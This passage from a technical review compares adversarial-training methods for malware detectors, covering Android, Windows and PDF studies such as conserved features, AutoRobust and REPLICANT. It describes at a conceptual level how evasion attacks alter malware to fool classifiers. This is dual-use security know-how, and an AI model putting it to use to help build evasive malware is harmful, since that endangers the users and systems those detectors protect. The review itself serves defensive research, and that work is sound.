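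Such fractions may be useless for training a forest. A decision tree sorts inputs by comparing a feature with a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tree treats 0.03 the same as 0, so the altered file looks like the original. If the retrained tree instead places a cut-off at 0.01, it learns to treat the fraction as a sign of malware, but no real program has such a value. Either case would explain why accuracy stayed about the same on both unaltered files and AIMED's malware.

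The small budget could also explain MoEvA2's failure. MoEvA2 changed only byte-frequency features, which are among the few that a search can change meaningfully within a distance of 0.1. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the rules for those features are easier to satisfy, but the version without rules changed the same features.

In the earlier experiment, Simonetto and colleagues retrained a forest on MoEvA2's examples and attacked it with MoEvA2 again. The attack's success rate fell only from 39.3% to 37.7%. The training examples and the test attack were equally unrealistic, so a lack of realism cannot explain the poor result. The test attack had four times the budget used in training, which may be part of the reason. But the same procedure, with the same budgets, cut MoEvA2's success rate against a forest that classifies loan applications from 41.5% to 3.9%.

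The Windows experiment therefore shows that these approximate examples failed, but not that their lack of realism was the cause. A fairer test would generate the examples against the forest itself, allow changes as large as AIMED's, and compare vectors that obey the rules with vectors that break them.

### Varying the features and the classifier

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that the outcome depends on how several choices combine. The figures that follow come from the first version of the paper, of December 2024, which Bostani and colleagues revised in November 2025. They worked with Android apps and varied five things:

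- **Feature representation.** DREBIN is large and sparse, with 10,000 yes-or-no features selected from about 1.5 million. RAMDA is compact, with 379.
- **Classifier.** They trained a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features and so separates the classes with a flat boundary.
- **Budget.** The attack could change between 5 and 100 features, and up to 800 in an additional test.
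- **Share of adversarial examples.** They altered between 20% and 100% of the malware in each training batch, and 50% in most experiments.
- **Domain constraints.** They trained either on vectors from PGD and JSMA or on the output of two attacks that produce working apps. PK-Greedy is the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that inserts code from benign apps, and EvadeDroid is a black-box attack.

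The researchers tested every hardened detector against both attacks that produce working apps. The features are binary and the budget is the number that can change, so an approximate example, made by changing only the feature vector, could differ from the original by as much as a working adversarial app. This avoids the mismatch in distance that affected the Windows experiment.

Bostani and colleagues also adjusted their scores. A limit on how many features an attack may change protects even an undefended detector, and they did not want to credit training with that protection. Their measure is

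$$R_{AT} = R_h - (R_{v1} - R_{v2})$$

where R_h is the share of the limited attack's malware that the hardened detector catches. R_v1 is the share that the undefended detector catches of the same malware, and R_v2 is the share it catches when the attack has no limit. If the undefended detector catches 40% with the limit and 10% without it, the limit accounts for 30 points, and a hardened detector that catches 85% scores 55%. Even a perfect detector would score only 70% in this example, so scores are best compared between detectors facing the same attack with the same budget.

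### What working examples changed on Android

The table gives the adjusted scores for the neural network. Each group of three rows uses one budget for both training and testing.

| Features and budget | Trained on | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, 50 changes | PGD | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| | JSMA | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| | PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.5% |
| DREBIN, 80 changes | PGD | 26.4% | 29.6% |
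| | JSMA | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| | EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA, 90 changes | PGD | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| | JSMA | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| | PK-Greedy | 71.0% | 31.6% |
| RAMDA, 50 changes | PGD | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| | JSMA | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| | EvadeDroid | 94.3% | 85.5% |

With the DREBIN features, changed feature vectors, which are quick to produce, were the better choice for a defender who does not know which attack to expect. Training on PK-Greedy's examples protected against PK-Greedy but almost not at all against EvadeDroid, while training on JSMA's vectors gave substantial protection against both. Training on EvadeDroid's examples did not protect well even against EvadeDroid. Working examples may cover too little of such a large feature space. McFadden and colleagues similarly found that a greedy attack repeatedly used a small set of changes.

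With the compact RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid gave the best protection against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues conclude that realistic attacks are better than unrealistic ones for hardening neural networks on such features, but their figures support this only for training on EvadeDroid. The network trained on PK-Greedy scored 31.6% against EvadeDroid, about half the score of the networks trained on changed feature vectors.

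Training on working examples had a clearer advantage in detecting ordinary malware, at least for the simpler classifiers. With RAMDA features and a budget of 25 changes, the SVM's F1 score fell from 71.3 to 51.8 after PGD training and to 54.6 after JSMA training, but only to 70.9 after PK-Greedy training. Bostani and colleagues explain that impossible vectors can lie among benign apps, where a flat boundary cannot separate them without misclassifying real apps. A neural network can curve its boundary around them, and its F1 score stayed within about 1.5 points of the original whichever examples it trained on.

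The PGD-trained SVM looked very robust in that experiment, scoring 84.9% against PK-Greedy, while the SVM trained on PK-Greedy scored 45.1%. But unlike the raw-byte studies, Bostani and colleagues' study did not reset the thresholds to equalise false alarms, so part of the 84.9% may come from flagging more apps overall, both benign and malicious.

Training on stronger approximate examples did not reliably produce better detectors. PGD's vectors raised the loss more than JSMA's, yet the detector trained on JSMA's vectors was more robust in 137 of 240 comparisons. Allowing more than 100 changes brought little or no benefit and sometimes made the detector weaker. Raising the share of adversarial examples in training made the SVM with DREBIN features more robust but considerably worse at ordinary detection.

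### Where the two studies disagree

Bostani and colleagues list five pitfalls in earlier evaluations. Two apply directly to the Windows experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which tested malware detectors against a single attack, AIMED, and used a single set of features. The Android results show why both matter. If DREBIN had been tested against PK-Greedy alone, PK-Greedy would have appeared to be the best source of training examples for it, but adding EvadeDroid to the test reverses that conclusion. The other pitfalls are testing with attacks that could not produce working malware, crediting training with protection that comes from the attack's limits, and failing to keep the random choices made during training constant.

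A fixed random seed, their remedy for the last of these, makes an experiment repeatable but does not show how much of the result is due to chance. With RAMDA features, the PGD-trained decision tree scored 58.1% against PK-Greedy with a budget of 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. A real effect of the budget is unlikely to fall and rise so sharply. Several runs with different seeds would show which of the smaller differences in the study are reliable.

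Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on changed feature vectors gave malware detectors no protection, while Bostani and colleagues found that it gave substantial protection in many cases. The closest match to the Windows forest is the Android decision tree with DREBIN features. Against PK-Greedy, it scored 32.1% after PGD training, 46.8% after JSMA training and 3.0% after training on PK-Greedy itself, almost the reverse of the Windows result. But this was a "soft" tree, which is trained with gradients like a neural network, so PGD could attack it directly, which was impossible with the forest.

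The studies also differ in operating system, attacks and training procedure, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. Training on changed feature vectors does not always protect neural networks either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), a study of detectors that adapt to new malware, found that PGD-based training did not consistently help against an attack that produces working programs.

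Both groups agree that training helps most when the examples change the same features as the real attack. Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during attacks, and found considerable overlap in cases where protection carried over, including training on JSMA with RAMDA features. A defender needs some real adversarial examples to measure this overlap. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose collecting a set of these and steering PGD towards their direction and distance, though they did not test the idea. AIMED would take about 75 minutes to produce a hundred such examples.

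## Limiting feature changes to those malware can make

MoEvA2's rules excluded impossible vectors, but its examples did not protect the Windows forest. A defender can also forbid changes that would stop the malware from working, while still training on feature vectors. Bostani and colleagues (2024) argue that real attacks can reach only some regions of the feature space, so training has to correct the detector's mistakes only there.

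### Adding features but never removing them

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker add Windows function calls to a program but not remove them. Each entry in the feature vector is 1 if the program contains a call to a particular function and 0 if it does not, so the attacker may only change 0s to 1s. Removing a call could disable the malware, while adding an unnecessary one should not change its behaviour.

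Suppose there are only six functions, and a malicious program calls the first and the third.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Functions 2 and 6 added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Functions 2 and 6 added, function 1 removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

In symbols, the set of allowed vectors for a program x with m features is

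$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\bar{x}\in\{0,1\}^m : x\wedge\bar{x}=x\}$$

where x ∧ x̄ has a 1 only in the places where both vectors do. The condition holds exactly when x̄ keeps every 1 in x. The six-entry program has four zeros that the attacker can change or leave, so it has 2⁴ = 16 allowed vectors, including the original, out of 64 possible ones. The real dataset had 22,761 functions. A program that calls 100 of them has 2²²·⁶⁶¹ (two to the power 22,661) allowed vectors, so the defender has to search for harmful ones.

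Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four searches, all guided by the detector's gradient. Two let features take fractional values for 50 steps of 0.02, just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1, and then round the result. One rounds at a fixed cut-off, and the other draws a random cut-off for each feature, so a value of 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1. Both then restore any original feature the search lowered. The remaining two searches keep every feature at 0 or 1. One can switch on many features at each step, and the other switches on only the most damaging one.

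They trained a neural network with each search, replacing the malware in every batch with its altered version. They left the benign files alone, because the makers of benign software have no reason to want it flagged. They also trained a network with an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues, and attacked every network with all five methods. The table gives the share of malicious test vectors that each network missed.

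| Training | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many features per step | One feature per step | Grosse's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Many features per step | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| One feature per step | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
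| Grosse's method | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Random rounding was clearly the best source of training examples. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the variety it produced, which over the whole of training amounted to about four times as many distinct malware vectors as in ordinary training. Adding one feature at a time produced hardly any extra variety, and the resulting network resisted only the attack used to train it.

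These results are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody built a program from any of the vectors, and all the networks raised far too many false alarms for practical use. The undefended network wrongly flagged 8.2% of benign files. The network trained with random rounding wrongly flagged 11.8%, so some of its apparent robustness comes from flagging more files overall.

The add-only rule is also a rough description of what attackers can do. It sets no limit on the number of additions, so it allows a vector that contains all 22,761 functions. It also forbids every removal, although malware may contain features it does not need. Training under the rule may therefore never include examples with those features removed.

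If attackers could only add features, a defender would not need adversarial training. A monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature is added, would resist every such attack by design. But monotonicity restricts what the detector can learn from signs that a file is benign. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), earlier monotonic models gained robustness against some attacks but lost significant detection performance.

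### Retraining PDF detectors on real files and on vectors

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) compared feature-space training with training on working malware, then looked for a more accurate limit than the add-only rule. They studied malicious PDFs, many of which carry harmful JavaScript.

A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Two of the four detectors in the study, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, use this structure. Each of their features records whether the file contains a particular structural path, the shortest chain of references from the document's root to an object. SL2013 has 6,087 such features, and Hidost, which merges paths with similar meanings, has 961.

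The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R keeps these as numbers on a common scale, and PDFRate-B records only whether each is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines with curved decision boundaries, so differences between them come mostly from their features.

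The main attack, EvadeML, produces working malicious PDFs by inserting, deleting and swapping objects in an existing one. It runs the results in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to check that they still do harm, then develops the most promising versions further. It needs no access to the detector beyond its scores. Because EvadeML can delete objects, it can make changes that the add-only rule forbids.

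Tong and colleagues attacked each detector, added the successful examples to its training data, and retrained it. They repeated this until the attack found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out of training and measured evasion robustness, the share of these files for which the attack failed.

Retraining SL2013 on EvadeML's output raised its evasion robustness from 16% to 96% and did little harm to ordinary detection. The ten rounds took about six days on two servers and produced at most 400 training examples, because each round attacked only 40 files. The bottlenecks were the sandbox and EvadeML's searches, which took longer as the detector improved, just as the attacks on raw-byte detectors did.

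For the cheaper version, the researchers replaced EvadeML with a search for a vector x that minimises

$$Q(x)=f(x)+\lambda\,c(x_M,x)$$

Here f is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious, and x_M is the vector of the original malware. The cost c grows with the distance between the modified vector and x_M, and λ sets its weight. The search picks a feature at random, changes it if that lowers Q, and repeats this until no single change helps. It then restarts from other random points and keeps the best result.

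Retraining on these vectors raised SL2013's evasion robustness only to 60%, and many of the EvadeML files that failed to evade detection scored only just above the threshold. Each vector takes very little computation, but at its most robust setting the method needed so many more rounds before the search found no more weaknesses that training took almost as long as with EvadeML.

### Finding the features that malware needs

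Tong and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. Some of the vectors describe files that would no longer do harm, which adds noise to the training data. The search also skips vectors that a real attack could produce, because impossible ones score better on the measure it uses.

A malicious PDF that relies on JavaScript illustrates both problems. The path to the script is a strong sign of malware, so an unrestricted search can lower the score by switching that feature off. The result describes a file without its harmful script but is still labeled malicious in the training data. The detector also trains less on files like those EvadeML makes, which keep the script and change what surrounds it.

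The researchers' remedy was to identify conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without destroying the malicious behaviour. They found these by experiment:

1. They deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the remaining file in the sandbox. If the file still did harm, the corresponding feature was not conserved.
2. They replaced each object that had passed the first test with one from a benign PDF and ran the file again. If it still did harm, they removed that feature from the list as well.
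3. They combined the lists from many files, because malware differs in what it needs. They dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. A feature that 10 files needed and 30 did not would go, along with any features that depended on it.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript. The others include the document's list of pages and the entry that triggers an action when the file opens.

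Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a simpler version of SL2013 to select the eight most useful features for telling malware from benign files, only three of those selected were conserved. The selection had to grow to 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. In another test, they put a higher penalty on changing features that were more common in malware than in benign files. Evasion robustness after retraining was 10%, below the original detector's 16%. A feature can be typical of malware because of its writers' habits, which they can change, and a feature that malware needs may be just as common in benign files.

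Two paths in the training data show the difference. They always appeared in the same files, so no statistical method could separate them. Yet only one was conserved, and EvadeML sometimes deleted the other without harming the malware.

### What fixing those features changed

The improved search minimises the same Q(x) but must leave the conserved features as they are:

$$x_i = x_{M,i}\quad\text{for every conserved feature } i$$

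For SL2013, this fixes eight features and lets the other 6,079 change in either direction. The add-only rule would have fixed every feature present in the file. The table compares the evasion robustness of three detectors after each kind of retraining. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on unrestricted vectors | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
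|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 60% | 87% |
| PDFRate-R (content, numbers) | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate-B (content, yes or no) | 100% | – | 100% | – |

These figures come from successive versions of the study, the last of which Tong and colleagues published in 2019. Hidost's evasion robustness also started low, at 2%, and training on unrestricted vectors again did not make it robust enough.

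Holding eight of the 6,087 features fixed closed three-quarters of the gap between unrestricted vectors and real files. Fixing only the JavaScript features, which an expert would probably have chosen without sandbox tests, did even better against EvadeML, reaching 100%. It is unclear why the shorter list helped more, or how much the exact list matters, since Tong and colleagues found that such expert choices were usually, but not always, enough.

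The study does not report a training time for the restricted search comparable to EvadeML's six days. Finding the conserved features also takes sandbox time, and a file with 50 structural paths needs 50 runs for the first step alone. But the defender does this work only once, while retraining on real files needs the sandbox in every round.

### Why content features behaved differently

Unrestricted vectors worked as well as real files for PDFRate-R, and Tong and colleagues conclude that the choice of features matters a great deal. One plausible explanation is that PDFRate's 135 features are mostly totals and measurements for the whole file, with no direct equivalent of a single path that carries the malicious script. Inserting or deleting objects shifts many of these features at once, and an unrestricted search may cover those shifts reasonably well even if it gets the exact combinations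 wrong.

PDFRate-B complicates this account. It used the same 135 features as PDFRate-R, reduced to yes-or-no values, yet it resisted every EvadeML attack before any retraining. EvadeML may have had too few useful changes available, because adding more of something a file already contains changes a count but not a yes-or-no value. PDFRate-B's 100% after retraining is not evidence that the training worked, since it already resisted every attack.

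Retraining on vectors made PDFRate-R 100% robust, but it left ordinary detection worse than retraining on EvadeML's files did, with a ROC AUC slightly below 99% instead of above 99.99%. The loss was concentrated at false positive rates below 15%, the only range in which a defender could use the detector. If the threshold were reset to allow one false alarm per thousand benign files, the detector retrained on vectors might miss much more malware and might no longer be 100% robust.

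Conserved features do not help with PDFRate-R, because the method for finding them works only with yes-or-no features. Malware may need a JavaScript object, but it is harder to say what file size or keyword count it needs. Tong and colleagues left this problem to later work. It is serious for Windows detectors that use the EMBER features, many of which are sizes, counts and proportions.

### Protection against other attacks

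Against EvadeML alone, retraining SL2013 on real files worked better than retraining it on vectors with conserved features fixed, by 96% to 87%. Tong and colleagues then tested the detectors against other attacks that also produce working PDFs. Detectors hardened with the restricted vectors were highly robust to all of these attacks, but some of them badly defeated the detectors hardened with EvadeML.

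EvadeML is a powerful attack, but its few hundred examples reflect the changes its search tends to find. The feature-space search can combine changes to thousands of features and starts from many random points, so it probably prepares the detector for a wider range of attacks. The Android results with the large DREBIN feature set also suggest this.

More surprisingly, the protection held even against attacks that could get round the conserved features, although such attacks break the assumption behind the training. The retrained SL2013 still used all 6,087 features, and fixing a few of them during the search apparently forced it to learn from changes to the rest without making it rely on the fixed ones alone. A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but other attacks evaded it, and it was also poor at telling ordinary malware from benign files.

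Tong and colleagues could not fully explain this result. Their evidence also comes from one file format and one type of classifier, with 100 test files for the main attack. PDF malware may be an unusually favourable case because so much of it depends on JavaScript, although 14% of the malicious files in their test data contained none.

### Learning the limits from data

Both approaches require someone to know or discover which feature changes malware can make. The sandbox method needs working malware, a reliable test of whether it still does harm, and files that software can take apart and reassemble. It may also need repeating when attackers adopt new techniques. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the limits automatically, though much of the recent work is on tabular data in other fields.

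The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes limits on which features can change, what values each can take, and how features relate to one another. It identifies five studies that extract limits automatically, using methods such as correlation analysis and logical rule mining. The search can still produce impossible examples if the limits are incomplete, and badly specified limits can rule out too much.

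One such method is CaFA, which *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses to attack tabular data. CaFA first mines the data for rules about which values never occur together. It then alters an example by following the gradient, treating whole numbers, continuous quantities and categories separately. A logic solver checks the result against the rules, and if the example breaks any of them, CaFA adjusts some of its features until it complies.

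Enforcing limits doesn't have to take much computation. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unrestricted attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 in a column meant to hold only category codes. A restricted version produced sensible values, and the extra step added little to the total time.

For malware, the harder problem is that rules mined from existing files may not describe what an attacker can do. For example, because the two PDF paths always occurred together, a rule-mining program would produce a rule that no file can have one without the other. That rule would forbid a change that EvadeML makes. An attacker can break patterns found in existing files as long as the new file works.

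*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses simpler limits. It gives each feature a lower and an upper bound, and uses an approximate mapping to turn changed vectors back into programs. These bounds can express the add-only rule by giving a feature that is present a lower bound of 1 and letting one that is absent change from 0 to 1. Bounds on single features don't account for side effects, but McFadden and colleagues explain that Android attacks that insert benign code do.

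The most direct evidence that learned limits help malware detectors comes from *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification* (Bostani, Zhao and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024). They learned the constraints on Android apps in the feature space and generated training vectors that obeyed them. Detectors trained this way outperformed those trained on vectors limited only by distance. Robustness improved by 77.9% against working malware made with kinds of change not used in training. This is an improvement over a starting level, so it is not comparable with the 87% for SL2013.

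Training was also up to 70 times faster than with working adversarial apps. Bostani's dissertation, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (2025), presents the method as more efficient than building altered apps and as offering broader protection. The test against unfamiliar kinds of change supports the claim of broader protection and suggests that, at least for Android apps, the learned limits did not exclude too many of the changes that attackers can make.

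## Simulating valid program changes without building the program

A defender can start from program changes instead of using the previous section's limits to rule out impossible feature vectors. The defender lists changes known to keep a program working, records how each one affects the detector's input, and searches over those records. Every training example then corresponds to a list of changes that someone could make to a real program, though nobody has to make them. The search also avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem, because it never has to turn a vector back into a program.

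### Searching over recorded effects

Pierazzi and colleagues made such records for their Android attack by inserting each fragment of benign code into a nearly empty app and noting which yes-or-no features appeared. If a malicious app has the vector x and a fragment has the recorded effect r, the predicted vector of the altered app is

$$x' = x \vee r$$

where ∨ puts a 1 wherever either vector has one. Suppose x is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and r is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The prediction is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), so the fragment adds only the second feature, because the app already had the fourth. A second fragment means repeating the operation with another r.

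This takes almost no computation. Pierazzi and colleagues describe the search time as almost negligible, whereas inserting the chosen fragments into the app took up to 100 seconds in most cases and about half an hour at worst. A defender who only wants training data can stop at the predicted vector and skip the insertion, which an attacker has to carry out.

Their greedy search always tried the most promising fragment first. Two later studies used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Through trial and error, the agent improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward.

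### AutoRobust: editing reports of program behaviour

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) hardened a neural network used in a popular commercial antivirus product. The network classifies reports from a sandbox that runs each program for 150 seconds. Attacking it with real programs would require a new sandbox run for every version, so the paper's method, AutoRobust, edits the reports instead.

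A report consists of 13 lists covering the files and registry keys (Windows settings) that the program used, the commands it ran, the system functions it loaded, the services it created or started, and its mutexes, which are named locks that programs use to avoid interfering with one another. AutoRobust may add entries to any list, since a program can do something extra without disturbing its other work. It may replace entries in every list except the list of system functions, where a replacement could break the program. It may not remove entries, because that would generally require rewriting the source code.

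Replacements have to be consistent. If the malware writes a file and later runs it, a new name for that file has to appear among the files, the written files and the commands. AutoRobust therefore replaces every occurrence of the old name in the report.

The agent observes 32 numbers from one of the network's last layers. At each step it picks a kind of change, a list, and a source for the new text. Its reward depends mainly on how far the score for the correct class falls. It can make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes per report, which are generous limits because an average report has about 1,000 entries.

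Training takes 15 rounds. In each round, a new agent learns to evade the current detector, and the detector then trains on a mixture of original and altered reports, all correctly labelled. Each round needs a new agent because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, while a new one with the same allowed changes could still evade it. For the same reason, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured the final robustness with another new agent, on reports that neither it nor the detector had been trained on.

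They hardened one model that separates malware from benign programs and another that identifies the malware's family. For comparison, they also trained each model on changes that followed its gradient.

| Model | Adversarial training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or benign | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
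| | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 100% to about 0%, but the 100% applies only to the family model. An attack on that model succeeds when the probability of the correct class drops to 0.5 or less, so the malware doesn't have to be classified as benign. For the model that decides whether a program is malicious, the fall is from 74–80% to 0–1.6%.

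Gradient-based training barely helped. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that following the gradient mostly leads to inputs that no program could produce, or to changes that no attacker would want. This agrees with what Dyrmishi and colleagues found for Windows malware. But the comparison favours AutoRobust, because every detector was tested against the kind of attack that AutoRobust trains on. An attack that neither detector had trained on would have been a fairer test.

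The data may also have made the task easier. All 17,600 malicious programs came from three families, which the researchers chose because they show their harmful behaviour without an internet connection. After hardening, the family model relied most on system functions, the only entries that the attack cannot replace. This is sensible if attackers really cannot change them, much like relying on the conserved features of a PDF. However, a few characteristic functions might be enough to recognise three families but much less useful against malware in general.

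The accuracy of 99.1% also does not determine the false positive rate. About a third of the 26,200 programs were benign. If the test set had the same mix and every error were a false positive, the detector would wrongly flag about 2.7% of benign programs, far more than the 0.1% used for the raw-byte detectors.

### What the guarantee requires

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Suppose the attacker's reward is 1 for evading the detector within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that the detector withstands the best possible policy. The expected reward of that policy is then

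$$0 \times p + 1 \times (1-p) = 1-p$$

For example, if the best policy evades the detector with 3% of the malware, its expected reward is 0.03 and the detector is robust with probability 0.97.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Finding the best policy is harder, and reinforcement learning with limited training may not find it. A trained agent's success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the best policy's. If an agent succeeds 1.6% of the time, a better one might still succeed 10% of the time. The agents in the experiments also trained on a different reward, based on the detector's score, so even the best policy for that reward might not evade the detector as often as possible.

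The guarantee also covers only one fixed detector, one set of allowed changes and one limit on the number of steps. Retraining the detector requires repeating the measurement, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can make a change outside that set.

### REPLICANT: learning which code to add

REPLICANT, the Android attack by McFadden and colleagues, searches over the recorded effects of code fragments from benign apps. Of these fragments, 3,143 are useful for the large DREBIN feature set and 1,739 for the compact RAMDA set. Fragments can add features but not remove them, and a filter excludes any fragment that would add nothing new or conflict with code already chosen.

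The state is the malware's current feature vector. At each step the agent either submits the malware to the detector or chooses a fragment to add. It receives 100 points for evading the detector and loses one point for each added fragment and each failed submission, which encourages it to succeed with few changes and few queries.

In the black-box tests, the agent first practised on a substitute detector trained on different data. It then attacked the target, which returned only a verdict of malicious or benign. McFadden and colleagues tried 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, covering seven types of detector, three feature sets and two training years. REPLICANT evaded the target for 78.8% of the malware within 20 queries, averaging 7.4 queries per sample. When the substitute and the target had the same design, features and training year, success rose to 96.6% and the average fell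 to 3.6 queries.

The strongest earlier Android attack in the comparison was APG, the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which succeeded 65.2% of the time with the same fragments and query limit. Choosing fragments at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the attacks' success came from the fragments, and the learned policy added about 19 percentage points.

McFadden and colleagues also submitted malware that REPLICANT had altered to fool the substitute to the target, without further changes. Only 43.3% of it evaded detection. Examples made for one detector are therefore much less effective against another, which gives a defender a further reason to attack the current model during training instead of reusing a fixed collection of examples.

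### Fifteen rounds of hardening

For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues gave the agent full access to the detector. The agent no longer had to decide when to submit, and its reward was the drop in the malware score after each fragment. In each of 15 rounds, a new agent trained against the current detector. The researchers added every distinct evasive example it found to the detector's training data and retrained the detector.

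New examples became scarce as the detectors improved. In a smaller experiment on one training year, the first round produced 16,209 new examples and the fifth only 1,717. Doubling the agent's training after every five rounds allowed it to keep producing examples for longer, but the last round produced only 221. The first three rounds produced about two-thirds of all the examples.

The researchers hardened a second set of detectors with APG, using the same fragments. The table gives the success rates of both attacks, with full access to the detector, after 15 rounds on the DREBIN features.

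| Detector | REPLICANT-trained: REPLICANT attack | REPLICANT-trained: APG attack | APG-trained: REPLICANT attack | APG-trained: APG attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SecSVM (linear, with capped weights) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
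| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (trained by reinforcement learning) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The detectors varied widely around these means. APG training did not help the linear SVM, even against APG. Without that detector, APG's mean success after APG training would be about 25%. The gap between the two attacks was clearest for the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD. After APG training, they resisted APG fairly well, but REPLICANT still evaded them between 77% and 87% of the time. For DeepDrebin, the choice of training attack made little difference. HCC remained weak against APG whichever attack it was trained on.

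McFadden and colleagues measured ordinary detection with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of alarms that are correct, and R is the share of malware caught. In the first month of testing, the mean score fell by 5.6 points after REPLICANT training and by 3.1 points after APG training.

The linear SecSVM lost the most under REPLICANT training, falling from 78.7 to 60.8, while the random forest fell only from 83.3 to 81.8. The random forest was also the most robust detector in the study, so greater robustness did not always come with a large loss in detection. Bostani and colleagues also found the largest losses in linear classifiers, and suggest that these classifiers are too inflexible to fit new adversarial examples without undoing earlier corrections.

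These scores are a much looser standard than the clean detection rate. About one in ten apps in the dataset was malicious. In a sample of 1,000 apps with that ratio, a detector that flagged 100 apps and was right about 80 of them would have an F1 score of 80. It would also wrongly flag 20 of the 900 benign apps, or 2.2%. These detectors could be considerably less robust at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

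### Variety as an explanation

REPLICANT and APG drew on the same valid changes, so McFadden and colleagues attribute REPLICANT's advantage to the variety of its examples. These come from throughout an agent's training, while the agent is still exploring, so they include many different versions of each malicious app. APG is deterministic and does not explore.

The near-total failure of APG training on the linear SVM fits this account. A linear detector adds up the weights of the features present. If retraining removes the benefit of the few fragments that APG used, APG can switch to the next best of the thousands that remain. Fifteen rounds may not be enough to work through them all. The researchers did not test this explanation.

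The success of random rounding in the study by Al-Dujaili and colleagues also suggests that variety among the adversarial examples matters. Bostani and colleagues argue more generally that adversarial training has to cover many of a classifier's weak regions, and that finding examples it misclassifies with high confidence is not enough. AutoRobust needed new agents in every round, which suggests much the same thing, since different policies found different ways past the detector.

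However, part of this result could be due to REPLICANT producing more examples than APG. McFadden and colleagues count the new examples from REPLICANT training but not those from APG training. A defender could separate the effects of quantity and variety by training one detector on a random sample of REPLICANT's examples, equal in number to APG's, and another on the same number of examples chosen to be as similar as possible.

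Variety in the training files is also unlikely to be enough without some guidance from the detector. Lucas and colleagues trained raw-byte detectors on many different files produced by random displacement changes, but the detectors gained very little robustness. Training the Android detectors on randomly chosen fragments would be a useful comparison, especially because choosing fragments at random was a fairly strong attack in the black-box tests.

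### Computing time

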